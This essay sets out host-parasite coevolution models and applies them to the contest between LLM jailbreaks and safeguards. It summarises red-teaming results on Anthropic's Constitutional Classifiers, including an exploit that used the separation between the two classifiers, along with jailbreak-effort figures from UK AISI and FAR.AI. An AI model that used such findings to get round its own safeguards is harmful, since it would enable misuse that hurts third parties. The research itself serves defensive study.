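Tellier, Moreno-Gámez and Stephan (2013), in *Speed of adaptation and genomic footprints of host-parasite coevolution*, trace the expectation to two reviews, *Biological and biomedical implications of the co-evolution of pathogens and their hosts* (Woolhouse, Webster and colleagues, 2002) and *Host-parasite coevolution: insights from the Daphnia-parasite model system* (Ebert, 2008). Woolhouse and colleagues write that the two patterns have distinct time scales, but they don't compare the speeds directly. Their drawings, which illustrate model predictions and not measurements, show the arms race as a series of sweeps over 5,000 generations and the cycling of existing variants over 50.

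The same review explains why sweeps take so long. An arms race must wait for new variants to arrive by mutation or migration, and most of these are lost. A new variant starts as a single copy, and even if it is useful, its carrier may leave no offspring by chance. The probability that a useful variant survives this stage is about twice its selective advantage, so one that raises fitness by 5% is lost about nine times out of ten.

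A variant that survives must still spread through the whole population. Woolhouse and colleagues give the time this takes, in generations, as

t = (2/k) ln[p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))]

where k is the variant's selective advantage, p₀ its starting frequency and p₁ its final frequency. With k = 0.05, spreading from one copy in 10,000 to all but one takes about 740 generations. In a population of 1,000, it takes about 550, so the size of the advantage matters much more than the size of the population. (The formula applies to organisms with two copies of each gene. With one copy, as in the gene-for-gene models here, a sweep takes half as long.)

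Sweeps can be slow even when a disease is deadly. Woolhouse and colleagues give the examples of scrapie in sheep and HIV in humans, whose pathogens have long generation times. An allele that protects against such a disease could take hundreds of host generations to spread.

Trench warfare avoids most of these delays. Both variants are always present, so selection can change direction as soon as the mix of opponents changes, and neither variant has to spread from a single copy.

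Speed can also mean how quickly lasting changes build up in the genes. By that measure, an arms race is faster than cycling, even if it completes fewer cycles. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* associates arms races with rapid evolution of the genes involved, because each sweep leaves a lasting change in the DNA. Cycling brings old versions of the genes back, so many quick cycles may add up to little lasting change.

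### What the simulations found

Tellier and colleagues tested the expectation by counting cycles over 10,000 host generations in the simulations described earlier. The model should produce only arms races when the parasite has one generation per host generation, but it can also produce trench warfare when the parasite has two.

Tellier and colleagues gave populations of 1,000 and 10,000 the same mutation supply, setting twice the population size times the mutation rate to 0.02. Each side therefore produces an expected 0.01 new mutants per generation, or one every 100 generations.

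With 10,000 hosts and 10,000 parasites, trench warfare was clearly faster only when the costs of resistance and infectivity were high (u and b both around 0.2) and the cost of disease was intermediate (s around 0.5). With populations of 1,000, the model with two parasite generations was slightly faster if u and b were above 0.2 and s was above 0.3. For most other combinations, speed depended mainly on mutation supply. In the model with one parasite generation, where Tellier and colleagues examined this most closely, more mutation sped up the cycles and the costs had a minor effect.

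These results are less damaging to the older expectation than they may seem. The model with two parasite generations often fixed alleles despite its stable balance point, so much of the comparison was between two arms races, and their similar speeds are not surprising. In large populations, the speeds differed at costs where this model never fixed an allele and so produced trench warfare in the strict sense. The expectation therefore held in at least part of the range where the simulations could test it properly. That part may be unusual in nature, because costs of 0.2 are four times what Tellier and colleagues consider realistic.

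The small populations provide better evidence against using speed as a test. Drift prevented trench warfare in both models, but one still cycled slightly faster at high costs. So cycle speed can differ between models that show the same pattern. One possible reason is that selection acts on the parasites twice per host generation in the faster model, which could speed up its cycles whether or not alleles reach fixation.

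The 2013 abstract concludes that nobody can infer the pattern from cycle times. The abstract of the 2014 journal version claims only that trench warfare does not necessarily complete more cycles per unit of time than an arms race. This narrower claim fits the simulations better, since trench warfare was faster in some of them.

### What counted as a cycle

The counting method also makes the two speeds hard to compare. Tellier and colleagues measured a trench-warfare cycle from one peak in an allele's frequency to the next, which includes one fall and one rise. They measured an arms-race cycle as the time between successive fixations. If resistance and susceptibility take turns at fixation, however, a full return to the starting point includes two fixations, so counting every fixation would give twice as many cycles as counting only those of the same allele.

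Peaks are also harder to identify than fixations. In a population that stays near a stable balance, drift causes many small rises and falls that have little to do with selection. Tellier and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each run before counting peaks, and chose the amount of smoothing after trying a range of values. More smoothing removes small peaks, which lowers the peak count for trench warfare, but it has less effect on large swings between fixation and loss.

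These models also give each side only two alleles, so when resistance disappears and later returns, it comes from the same allele as before. In the sweeps that Woolhouse and colleagues drew, a series of different alleles spreads, and improvements accumulate on both sides. The simulations show how long a lost variant takes to reappear, which may be much shorter or longer than the time an entirely new variant takes to arise.

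### Speed near the balance point

The gene-for-gene formulas help explain why speed and pattern are only loosely connected. The calculations here come from the matrix for small swings in the model with one parasite generation and are not published results.

In that matrix, A and B are the cross effects of each side on the other, and D is the direct term. Each generation, the matrix turns a small deviation from balance through an angle θ, where

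tan θ = √(AB − D²/4)/(1 − D/2)

A full cycle is a turn of 2π, so the period is 2π/θ generations. When D is small, D²/4 is tiny and the period is close to 2π/√(AB). The cross effects therefore set the speed, while the swings grow if D is smaller than AB and shrink if it is larger.

With the earlier numbers (u = b = 0.05, s = 0.3 and c = 1), AB is about 0.0022. The table shows what happens as D changes.

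| Direct term | Period in generations | Size of the swings after one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 134 | 16% larger |
| D = 0.005 | 134 | 17% smaller |
| D = 0.05 | 155 | 98% smaller |

The first case ends in fixation and the second preserves both variants, but the peaks are 134 generations apart in both. The period is also 134 generations if D is zero and the parasites respond to the hosts' new share instead of the old one.

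Contrary to the older expectation, a stronger direct term makes the cycles slower, because the force that preserves both variants also resists the population's movement around its cycle. With D = 0.05, a swing almost vanishes before it completes one cycle.

The costs affect the period much more. When c = 1, B equals b and A simplifies to u(s − u)/(s(1 − u)). The periods without a direct term are then as follows.

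| Costs of resistance and infectivity (u = b) | Cost of disease (s) | Period in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.3 | 1,264 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 134 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 37 |

Low costs slow the cycle because they weaken selection against a variant that has stopped being useful. Once almost all parasites are infective, the cost of resistance determines how fast resistant hosts decline. The cost of disease matters less, unless it is barely larger than the cost of resistance. Märkle and Tellier likewise state that cycles get faster as the gap between these two costs widens.

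### Speed near fixation

The costs matter a lot near the balance point but had only a minor effect in the simulations, where populations often spent long periods with one allele fixed or nearly fixed. The formulas for small swings don't apply then, and further change may require a mutation.

Suppose that all hosts are susceptible and all parasites are infective, with u = b = 0.05 as before. Infectivity then gives a parasite no advantage, so a non-infective mutant would be about 5% fitter than the others. With the mutation supply that Tellier and colleagues used, one such mutant appears every 100 generations on average. By a rule of thumb in Woolhouse and colleagues, about one in ten of these mutants survives its first generations. The average wait for a successful mutant is therefore about 1,000 generations, more than seven times the period near the balance point. Its descendants then need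 roughly another 360 generations to take over a population of 10,000, if no resistant host appears first.

Once the parasites are non-infective, a resistant host has a fitness of 0.95 and a susceptible one has 0.70. This advantage is large enough that nearly half of the resistant mutants survive, so the wait is closer to 200 generations. The slowest step in the cycle is therefore the return of a variant with only a small fitness advantage.

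If mutation supply rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the wait of 1,000 generations falls to about 100, but the balance point remains unstable. This fits the finding that the speed of an arms race depends mainly on mutation supply. The two models also had similar speeds wherever both fixed alleles, because both populations spent much of their time waiting.

The same reasoning explains the exception at high costs. With u = b = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the period near balance is about 37 generations, although the exact period will differ in the model with two parasite generations. A population in trench warfare stays near balance, where cycles are quick. In the unstable model, the swings grow by about 70% per cycle and soon bring the population close to fixation. A non-infective mutant has a better chance of surviving at these costs, but the average wait is still at least 250 generations. Trench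 warfare avoids that wait, so it is clearly faster under these conditions.

A larger population affects this process by producing more mutants and by weakening drift, which changes how long alleles stay at or near fixation. *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model* compares the two effects in a different kind of arms-race model, where each side tries to keep a shared trait close to its own optimum. Larger populations did better because they had more mutations to draw on, while weaker drift generally helped very little. This suggests that mutation is the more important effect, although the study measured which side had more power over the trait, not cycle speed.

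### Births, deaths and disease

In *Neutral genomic signatures of host-parasite coevolution*, Živković, John and colleagues built a model that tracks the numbers of healthy and infected hosts over time. The model has no mutation, so an allele that disappears cannot return, and mutation supply cannot explain differences in cycle speed. They varied the hosts' birth and death rates and the effects of the disease, then counted the cycles.

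The number of cycles rose as the gap between the hosts' birth and death rates widened, and generally also when the disease killed more hosts. Faster transmission increased the number most noticeably when infection left hosts completely sterile. The researchers conclude that cycle speed depends mainly on the hosts' birth and death rates and less on the costs of resistance, infectivity and disease. Their results suggest a larger role for lost fertility than this conclusion does, which they call the crucial factor alongside births and deaths.

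When infection reduced fertility less, the cycles were faster and died down sooner. In a gene-for-gene example where infection caused complete sterility, the populations settled into a lasting cycle of about 100 time steps. When infection reduced fertility by only 30%, the variants' shares reached a steady mixture within 96 steps, and both variants persisted. A contest can therefore preserve its variants indefinitely and have a long-term cycle speed of zero, unless drift or another disturbance keeps the shares changing.

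More harmful disease makes cycles faster in Märkle and Tellier's model but slower in the model by Živković and colleagues. The two treat disease differently: the Živković model separates the loss of fertility from deaths and lets the number of infected hosts change. Someone working backwards from an observed speed could therefore take a faster cycle as a sign of either milder or more harmful disease, depending on the model.

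Cycle speed also does not reveal the genetic rules of infection. Živković and colleagues found that gene-for-gene and matching-allele models cycle equally fast when resistance and infectivity carry no fitness penalty, so counting cycles would not distinguish the two.

Population size can change the speed even in a model without mutation, for which Song and colleagues derived the frequency of small cycles around the balance point. With constant population sizes, the frequency depends on how much each side's variants differ in their effects on the other. When population sizes can change, the frequency also rises with the geometric mean of the host and parasite numbers. If both populations are ten times larger at balance and everything else is equal, the cycle is ten times faster, because hosts and parasites meet more often.

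When population sizes can change, total numbers also rise and fall, at a rate set by the hosts' birth rate and the parasites' death rate. In a pure matching-allele model, this second cycle has the same frequency as the one that depends on the variants, but in models closer to gene-for-gene, the two frequencies differ. At the gene-for-gene end, Song and colleagues' formulas give periods of about 5 and 13 time units with the values they used for their illustrations. Someone who counted peaks in the number of infections could easily record the faster cycle, which doesn't show whether variants are replacing one another.

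Song and colleagues also added direct frequency dependence by limiting how far the populations could grow. The cycles then shrank over time instead of staying the same size. As in the simpler calculation above, the effects of each side on the other can produce the rhythm of the cycles, and a separate factor can determine whether they last.

### What speed can still show

Cycle speed is informative if the mutation supply, population sizes and fitness penalties are known from other evidence. Tellier and colleagues state that predicting the speed of coevolution requires measuring mutation rates and effective population sizes in both host and parasite. The effective size is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of genetic drift, and is often much smaller than a headcount. With those measurements, researchers can calculate how fast an arms race could go and compare that with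 the observed speed.

Suppose a population produces one relevant mutant every 100 generations, no migrants arrive, and the costs are about 5%. By the calculation above, an arms race that depends on new mutants would need more than 1,000 generations per cycle on average. If researchers repeatedly observed a cycle every 134 generations, they could rule out repeated replacement by new mutants during the period they observed and conclude that the variants were already present.

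Regular cycles between two existing variants would not prove that both will persist. In the unstable model, small swings also have a period of 134 generations, and they grow by only 16% per cycle. Without drift, a small swing could go through about 30 cycles, lasting more than 4,000 generations, before it became a hundred times larger. An observer might therefore see many regular cycles shortly before one variant disappeared. Whether the swings are growing or shrinking is more informative than how often they occur.

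Slow cycles are even harder to interpret, because new variants may be arising rarely or old ones may be gradually replacing each other. With costs of 0.5%, the period near balance is about 1,260 generations, about as long as an arms race might take with costs of 5% and few mutations. At such low costs, both variants would survive drift only in a very large population, but the cycle would be slow even then.

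An estimate of mutation supply must also cover every gene that can affect the outcome. Tellier and colleagues expect more genes to mean more mutations per individual, which could make cycles faster and more numerous. Someone who measured mutation at only one resistance gene might underestimate how fast an arms race could cycle, and so mistake a fast arms race for trench warfare.

Märkle and Tellier give a related example of how independent measurements can help. They simulated host and parasite genes and tried to recover the conditions that had produced them. In one test, they treated the costs of resistance and infectivity as known and estimated the cost of disease and both population sizes. In another, they treated the population sizes as known and estimated all three costs. Both tests gave accurate estimates, especially when they combined host and parasite data. However, the method averaged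 genetic variation over 10 or 30 repeats of the same contest. A cycle count from a single history contains far less information, so more of the conditions would have to be known in advance.

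## How closely do jailbreaks and safeguards resemble parasites and hosts?

The resemblance is close enough for some of the biologists' reasoning to apply, but not their numbers. A deployed model corresponds to the host and a jailbreak to the parasite, and researchers have measured rough equivalents of the drawbacks that resistance has for hosts and infectivity has for parasites. However, developers design their patches, can install them across a whole service at once and can keep old ones indefinitely. Each of these differences from biology changes what the gene-for-gene model predicts.

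### Matching the terms

The table below is an inference from the two fields, not a published model. It treats the jailbreak, rather than its user, as the parasite because people copy, alter and pass on jailbreaks.

| Gene-for-gene term | Counterpart in AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A deployed model with its safeguards | Fairly well, but a few companies control most hosts |
| Parasite | A jailbreak, which people reuse if it works | Well |
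| Allele | One safeguard, present or absent; one version of a jailbreak | Fairly well, once someone decides whether to count wordings or mechanisms |
| Frequency | The share of traffic a safeguard covers; the share of attacks that use a jailbreak | Well for safeguards, but attacks are hard to count |
| Infection | The model gives forbidden help | Well |
| Generation | The time between safeguard updates; one round of attacks | Poorly, because neither has a fixed length |
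| Mutation | A new patch; a new jailbreak | Poorly, because people design both |
| Cost of resistance (u) | Extra computing and refusals of harmless requests | Well |
| Cost of infectivity (b) | Worse answers from a jailbroken model | Fairly well, but attackers can often avoid it |
| Cost of disease (s) | Harm from misuse | Poorly, because other people suffer most of it |
| Cost of a failed attack (c) | Lost time or a banned account | Poorly, because most attackers can try again |

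Disease harms the plant itself, which leaves fewer offspring, but most of the harm from a jailbreak falls on the victims of the misuse. The model works as well as before, and the developer is harmed only indirectly, through lawsuits, regulators or lost customers. In the gene-for-gene model, resistance can persist only if disease harms the host more than resistance does. A developer that bears little of the harm may therefore drop a safeguard that the public would want it to keep.

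Failure is also less serious for a jailbreaker than for a parasite. A parasite rarely survives a failed attack, but someone whose jailbreak fails loses a few minutes, may learn something about the safeguard, and tries again. Bans make failure worse for the jailbreaker, but not much worse if a new account is easy to get.

It is also unclear which genetic rules fit best. A jailbreak that gets past a model's classifier also works on the same model without the classifier, much as an infective parasite in the gene-for-gene model can attack any host. But a jailbreak fitted to one company's classifier may fail against another's, which is closer to the matching-allele model, where variety can persist even if neither resistance nor infectivity reduces fitness.

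### What a safeguard costs the developer

The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company builds them. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and forbid. A language model uses the rules to write many example conversations, which the company then translates, rewords and disguises for variety. The company trains two classifiers on the results. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off.

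The prototype was too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues count 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the participants' 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions.

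Anthropic then built a version with lower overhead that covered chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, it was the earlier version, with higher overhead, that withstood thousands of hours of human attack. The refusal figure is also imprecise, because it amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the increase as not statistically significant.

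The same page describes a public demonstration in February 2025, when Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Then four people did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic called borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

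Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, because one checked answers without the questions. They replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. This worked better but needed more computing, so they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to a full classifier. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces as it runs. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

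The next table compares the four designs they tested. A serious jailbreak here means one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
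| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The 40-fold cut in computing that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Relative to their version of the earlier design, the cut is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0, and describes the change in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The table gives a fairer comparison because it measures both designs on real traffic, where refusals fell by about a third.

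Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal one. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the final system had been no better than the earlier design, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The savings in computing are much better established than the gain in security.

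### What cheaper resistance predicts

Suppose that the added computing is the only cost of resistance, so that u falls from 0.237 to 0.01. These values probably overstate the cost, because computing is only part of what a developer spends, but the direction of the change is right. If the cost of disease is 0.3, the cost of infectivity is 0.05 and a parasite whose attack fails loses all its fitness (c = 1), the earlier formulas give the following results.

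| | u = 0.237 | u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant hosts at balance | 5% | 5% |
| Infective parasites at balance | 28% | 98% |
| Period near balance, in generations | 110 | 284 |

When resistance reduces a host's fitness less, infective parasites become more common, but resistant hosts do not. Simulations by Tellier and colleagues showed that small fitness losses also favour an arms race in finite populations.

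The prediction about parasites may carry over to jailbreaks. If most models have a good classifier, people will stop trying jailbreaks that can't get past it. Safeguards probably won't follow the prediction about hosts. Resistant plants decline once most parasites can overcome their resistance, but a developer that pays 1% extra for a classifier has little reason to remove it when one jailbreak gets through, since it still stops many others. Removing it would be more tempting if the developer paid 23.7% extra. Cheap safeguards may therefore keep old jailbreaks from recovering the way parasites do when hosts lose their resistance.

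### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this with harmless questions that have known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke the models, and compared the answers with those of the original models. Across eight kinds of attack, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The loss had no clear relation to how often an attack succeeded, and larger models lost about as much as smaller ones.

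Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with biology questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with the longest thinking time, lost 7.7%. The 2025 study may have reached a different result because its methods differed. Its worst losses came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the request, and Zhu and colleagues did not use such attacks. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

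How much a jailbreak lowers the model's performance also depends on what the attacker wants. Across all the models, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 12.0% on the test that relied most on recall and 21.8% on the one that needed the most reasoning. In a preliminary test where the model had to carry out a task and not just answer questions, the loss was 40%. Cunningham and colleagues report that two attacks on the earlier Constitutional Classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

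But these averages include many jailbreaks that no longer work, and only those that get past a safeguard count as infective. Most of the 28 could not defeat the classifiers Anthropic was using. Some complicated ones got through at least half the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The strongest attack, found by automated search, got past the classifiers on 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology questions and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Making it better at getting through did not increase that loss. Since attackers can choose the best method they know, the smallest loss of accuracy matters more than the average, and it is now close to zero.

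Attackers can often avoid even this penalty. An infective parasite incurs b on every plant, but a person who knows a jailbreak can save it for guarded models and ask an unguarded one directly. Finding a jailbreak takes time, but the finder only has to do it once, and others can copy it with almost no effort. Attackers therefore have little reason to return to weaker attacks, which favours an arms race.

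### Where the analogy breaks down

**Central control.** A company can install a new safeguard on every copy of a model in a single update. The safeguard's frequency on that model goes from 0 to 1 without any selection, so each change looks like a very fast selective sweep. This favours an arms race on the host's side. But companies run several models at once, and Anthropic had Constitutional Classifiers on only three of the five models that Zhu and colleagues tested. A company can also bring back a stored safeguard directly, while a host population needs a mutation or a migrant to regain a resistance gene it has lost.

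Developers can study an attack and design a response instead of waiting for a useful mutation, and they can prepare for attacks that nobody has tried. Sharma and colleagues' less compute-intensive system blocked 95% of test jailbreaks that used methods left out of its training. Attackers also design their methods, increasingly with automated help. If both sides can keep producing new variants, neither has to rely on old ones, which again favours an arms race.

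Design also makes broad defences easier to build. In simulations from *Host–pathogen coevolution promotes the evolution of general, broad-spectrum resistance*, coevolution with a pathogen allowed general resistance to persist under a wider range of fitness penalties and made specific resistance less common. A classifier that covers all help with chemical weapons is like general resistance, and a patch for one jailbreak is like specific resistance. Sharma and colleagues chose classifiers partly because training a model on individual successful attacks did not reliably protect it against similar ones in other settings.

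A saved jailbreak resembles a dormant seed, except that it needs no upkeep and never decays. *Bacteria-phage coevolution with a seed bank* describes an experiment in which bacterial populations with a seed bank had about twice as many genes with more than one variant as those without one, whether or not phages were present. Since seed banks promote direct frequency dependence, storage should favour trench warfare. But some seeds sprout even when conditions don't suit them, while people reuse an old jailbreak only if they expect it to work, so archiving a jailbreak preserves it but doesn't necessarily bring it back into use.

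Defenders also have archives of old jailbreaks. If a developer tests every new release against them and fixes any that work, the attackers' archive stays useless, which favours an arms race. If the developer skips these tests, an update may reopen an old gap and make stored jailbreaks work again.

Developers can't patch an open-weight model after someone downloads it, so old jailbreaks keep working on that copy. Attackers may not need them, though, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. Nikolić and colleagues taught a model to refuse, then found that retraining it restored its answers with little loss of accuracy.

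Unpatched copies could in principle also stabilise the contest over hosted models, much as migration does between fields with different fitness penalties. Tellier and Brown (2011) found that this works only when migration is neither too rare nor too common. In one of their examples, exchanging 3% of each population per generation preserved both variants, but exchanging 20% left only one. People can switch between AI models in seconds, so movement between them may well be too easy to have this effect.

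A jailbreak may have to get past refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring, just as a parasite may have to overcome several resistance genes. Sharma and colleagues found that 14% of a sample of attacks from the reward programme succeeded against refusal training alone. Adding a classifier for the user's input cut this to 2%, and adding one for the answers cut it to 0.5%. Layers of defence work best when they fail on different attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of their probe and classifier overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

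In Fenton and Brockhurst's simulations, small fitness penalties led hosts and parasites to accumulate genes and then abruptly lose them. Developers that can afford all their layers of safeguards don't need to remove any, so layered safeguards seem more likely to produce escalation without the sudden loss.

### Does anything act as direct frequency dependence?

In the gene-for-gene model, trench warfare also requires a variant to become less successful as it becomes more common. Monitoring may seem to have this effect on jailbreaks, since the more people use one, the sooner a developer is likely to notice and patch it. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public demonstration, but said that in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

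However, this effect is mostly indirect. The jailbreak fails because the safeguard has changed, not because other people are using the jailbreak. A calculation like the earlier ones, again not a published result, shows why this matters. Let y be how far a jailbreak's popularity is above its balance level, and z how far the defence against it is above its own. If the developer reacts to recent use and attackers react to the current defence, then:

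- next z = z + Ey
- next y = y − Fz

E is the strength of the developer's reaction and F is the strength of the attackers' reaction. The squared size of the eigenvalues is 1 + EF, so the swings grow, as they do in the basic gene-for-gene model. If the developer patches so fast that attackers face the new defence within the same period, the squared size is exactly 1 and the swings stay the same size, so faster patching does not stabilise the contest by itself.

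A truly direct effect would penalise current use without relying on a patch. For example, an automated system might restrict accounts only while many of them were sending similar attacks. This changes the second equation to next y = (1 − D)y − Fz, and the swings shrink if D is greater than EF. They also shrink if defences fade fast enough, for instance because a developer relaxes a classifier after an attack becomes rare. If the defence loses a fraction δ of its extra strength each period, δ must be greater than EF. A developer that lets its defences against old attacks fade could therefore produce trench warfare, while patches that never lapse would drive those attacks out. No study seems to have measured D or δ for a deployed model.

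Prize money can make a jailbreak method lose its value once someone else has used it to win, even if the classifiers stay the same. During its public demonstration, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, though it ended up also paying the other two successful participants. But such prizes affect people who attack for money, not those who want the forbidden help. They also reward new methods without giving anyone a reason to return to old ones, so they would encourage variety more than trench warfare.

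A similar effect could occur among defenders. If many companies used the same classifier, attackers would have more reason to study it, and it would protect each company less. This resembles the extra round of infection in Märkle and Tellier's model. The effect would give developers a reason to use different safeguards, but it remains a hypothesis.

### Which predictions carry over

Drawbacks affect jailbreaks and safeguards in the same direction as the biological models predict for parasites and hosts. Attackers have little reason to go back to weaker jailbreaks when a strong one barely reduces the quality of answers, and developers have little reason to remove a safeguard that has few drawbacks. Both conditions favour an arms race on hosted models. Direct frequency dependence is probably needed here too, but a developer could produce the same effect by letting old defences lapse, a decision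 with no obvious equivalent in biologists' models of resistance genes.

The number of people and programs looking for jailbreaks is a counterpart to mutation supply. More searching should produce new jailbreaks sooner, whether the old ones die out or persist, so a fast cycle may mainly reflect how much effort attackers are making. Biologists have the same problem with cycle speed.

The numerical predictions of host-parasite models do not apply to jailbreaks and safeguards. The predicted balance points and periods depend on hosts and parasites changing a little each generation according to their average success, whereas a company can change all its deployed models at once. Genetic drift also has no close counterpart for defenders, since a safeguard disappears because someone removes it, not because too few copies happened to reproduce. For downloaded weights, even the basic idea of coevolution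 does not apply, because attackers keep improving while the safeguards in each copy stay as they were at release.

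## How fast do jailbreaks and patches follow each other in deployed models?

Developers and testers have published too few dates to calculate how fast jailbreaks and patches follow each other. Measuring one full cycle requires three dates for the same system: when someone found a jailbreak, when the developer patched it, and when someone found the next one. Most published figures instead give the effort a tester needed, in hours or dollars. A few patches have dates, but hardly any come with a date for the jailbreak that followed.

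The effort needed to find a jailbreak can be very different from the calendar time it takes. A jailbreak that takes 1,000 hours to find would keep one full-time tester busy for about six months, but 500 people might find it in an afternoon if they divided the search well. Effort measures how well a safeguard resists a particular kind of attacker. The length of a cycle also depends on how many people are attacking and how quickly the developer responds.

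### How much work a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute took 10 minutes to jailbreak one unnamed system for biological misuse and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. These times measure the effort each jailbreak took, and the six months is not the time between two jailbreaks of the same system.

The two tasks also differed in that a public attack was enough for the earlier system, while the later one required a new attack, presumably because the public ones no longer worked. The 40-fold difference in effort is therefore between looking up a jailbreak and inventing one. The two attacks worked about equally well.

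Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls the time his team at the Institute needs to find a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The 30-fold gap between categories on one model is nearly as large as the gap between the two systems released six months apart. A series of these times that mixed categories or companies could show jailbreaks becoming harder to find even if no safeguard had changed.

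An attacker's type of access can matter just as much. The Institute found that open-weight models took far less time to break than well-defended hosted models, and about as long as poorly defended ones.

Models don't become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. When the Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their results in a public attack competition, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well the models resisted attack. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and training. If he is right, the effort needed to jailbreak a model should rise in steps, when a company invests, and mainly in the categories it chooses to protect.

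Testers also get better. Davies says that over two years, his team developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. He expects attacks to keep growing more complex, at least those from determined adversaries. A safeguard that took seven hours of testing to break in 2025 may therefore be stronger than one that took seven hours in 2023, and the time needed could stay the same while both sides improved.

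The Institute's 2026 figures are similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) reports that the Institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acts over many steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report on the Institute's findings from spring 2026, gives the same figure.

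For GPT-5.6, launched on July 9, 2026, OpenAI describes several rounds in which the Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model also seemed to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. However, unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the reasoning of the model that screens conversations, the exact wording of its rules and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in.

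The figures of more than seven hours in 2025, six hours in spring 2026 and "hours" that summer aren't comparable, so they don't establish a plateau. The 2025 figure is for biology, and the later ones are for cyberattacks. The inside access to GPT-5.6 probably also made its jailbreaks quicker to find.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, held up for much longer in a public reward programme. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random and at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one implies, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average. This calculation is not a published result, and it applies only to attackers like those in the programme.

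FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced the tests by Timm and colleagues on July 29, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with their automated toolkit. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family. FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

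These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also deliberately left some attacks out of the tests, so a model that passed may still be vulnerable to them.

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's toolkit 20 days after launch, although the Institute had broken it in every round of testing before launch. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI recombined known techniques, while the Institute's experts had inside access, and OpenAI had since worked to patch the jailbreaks they reported. Neither result shows how soon an outsider would find the next jailbreak. Automated search makes that even harder to predict, because an attacker with enough money can run many attempts at once.

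### How long a patch takes

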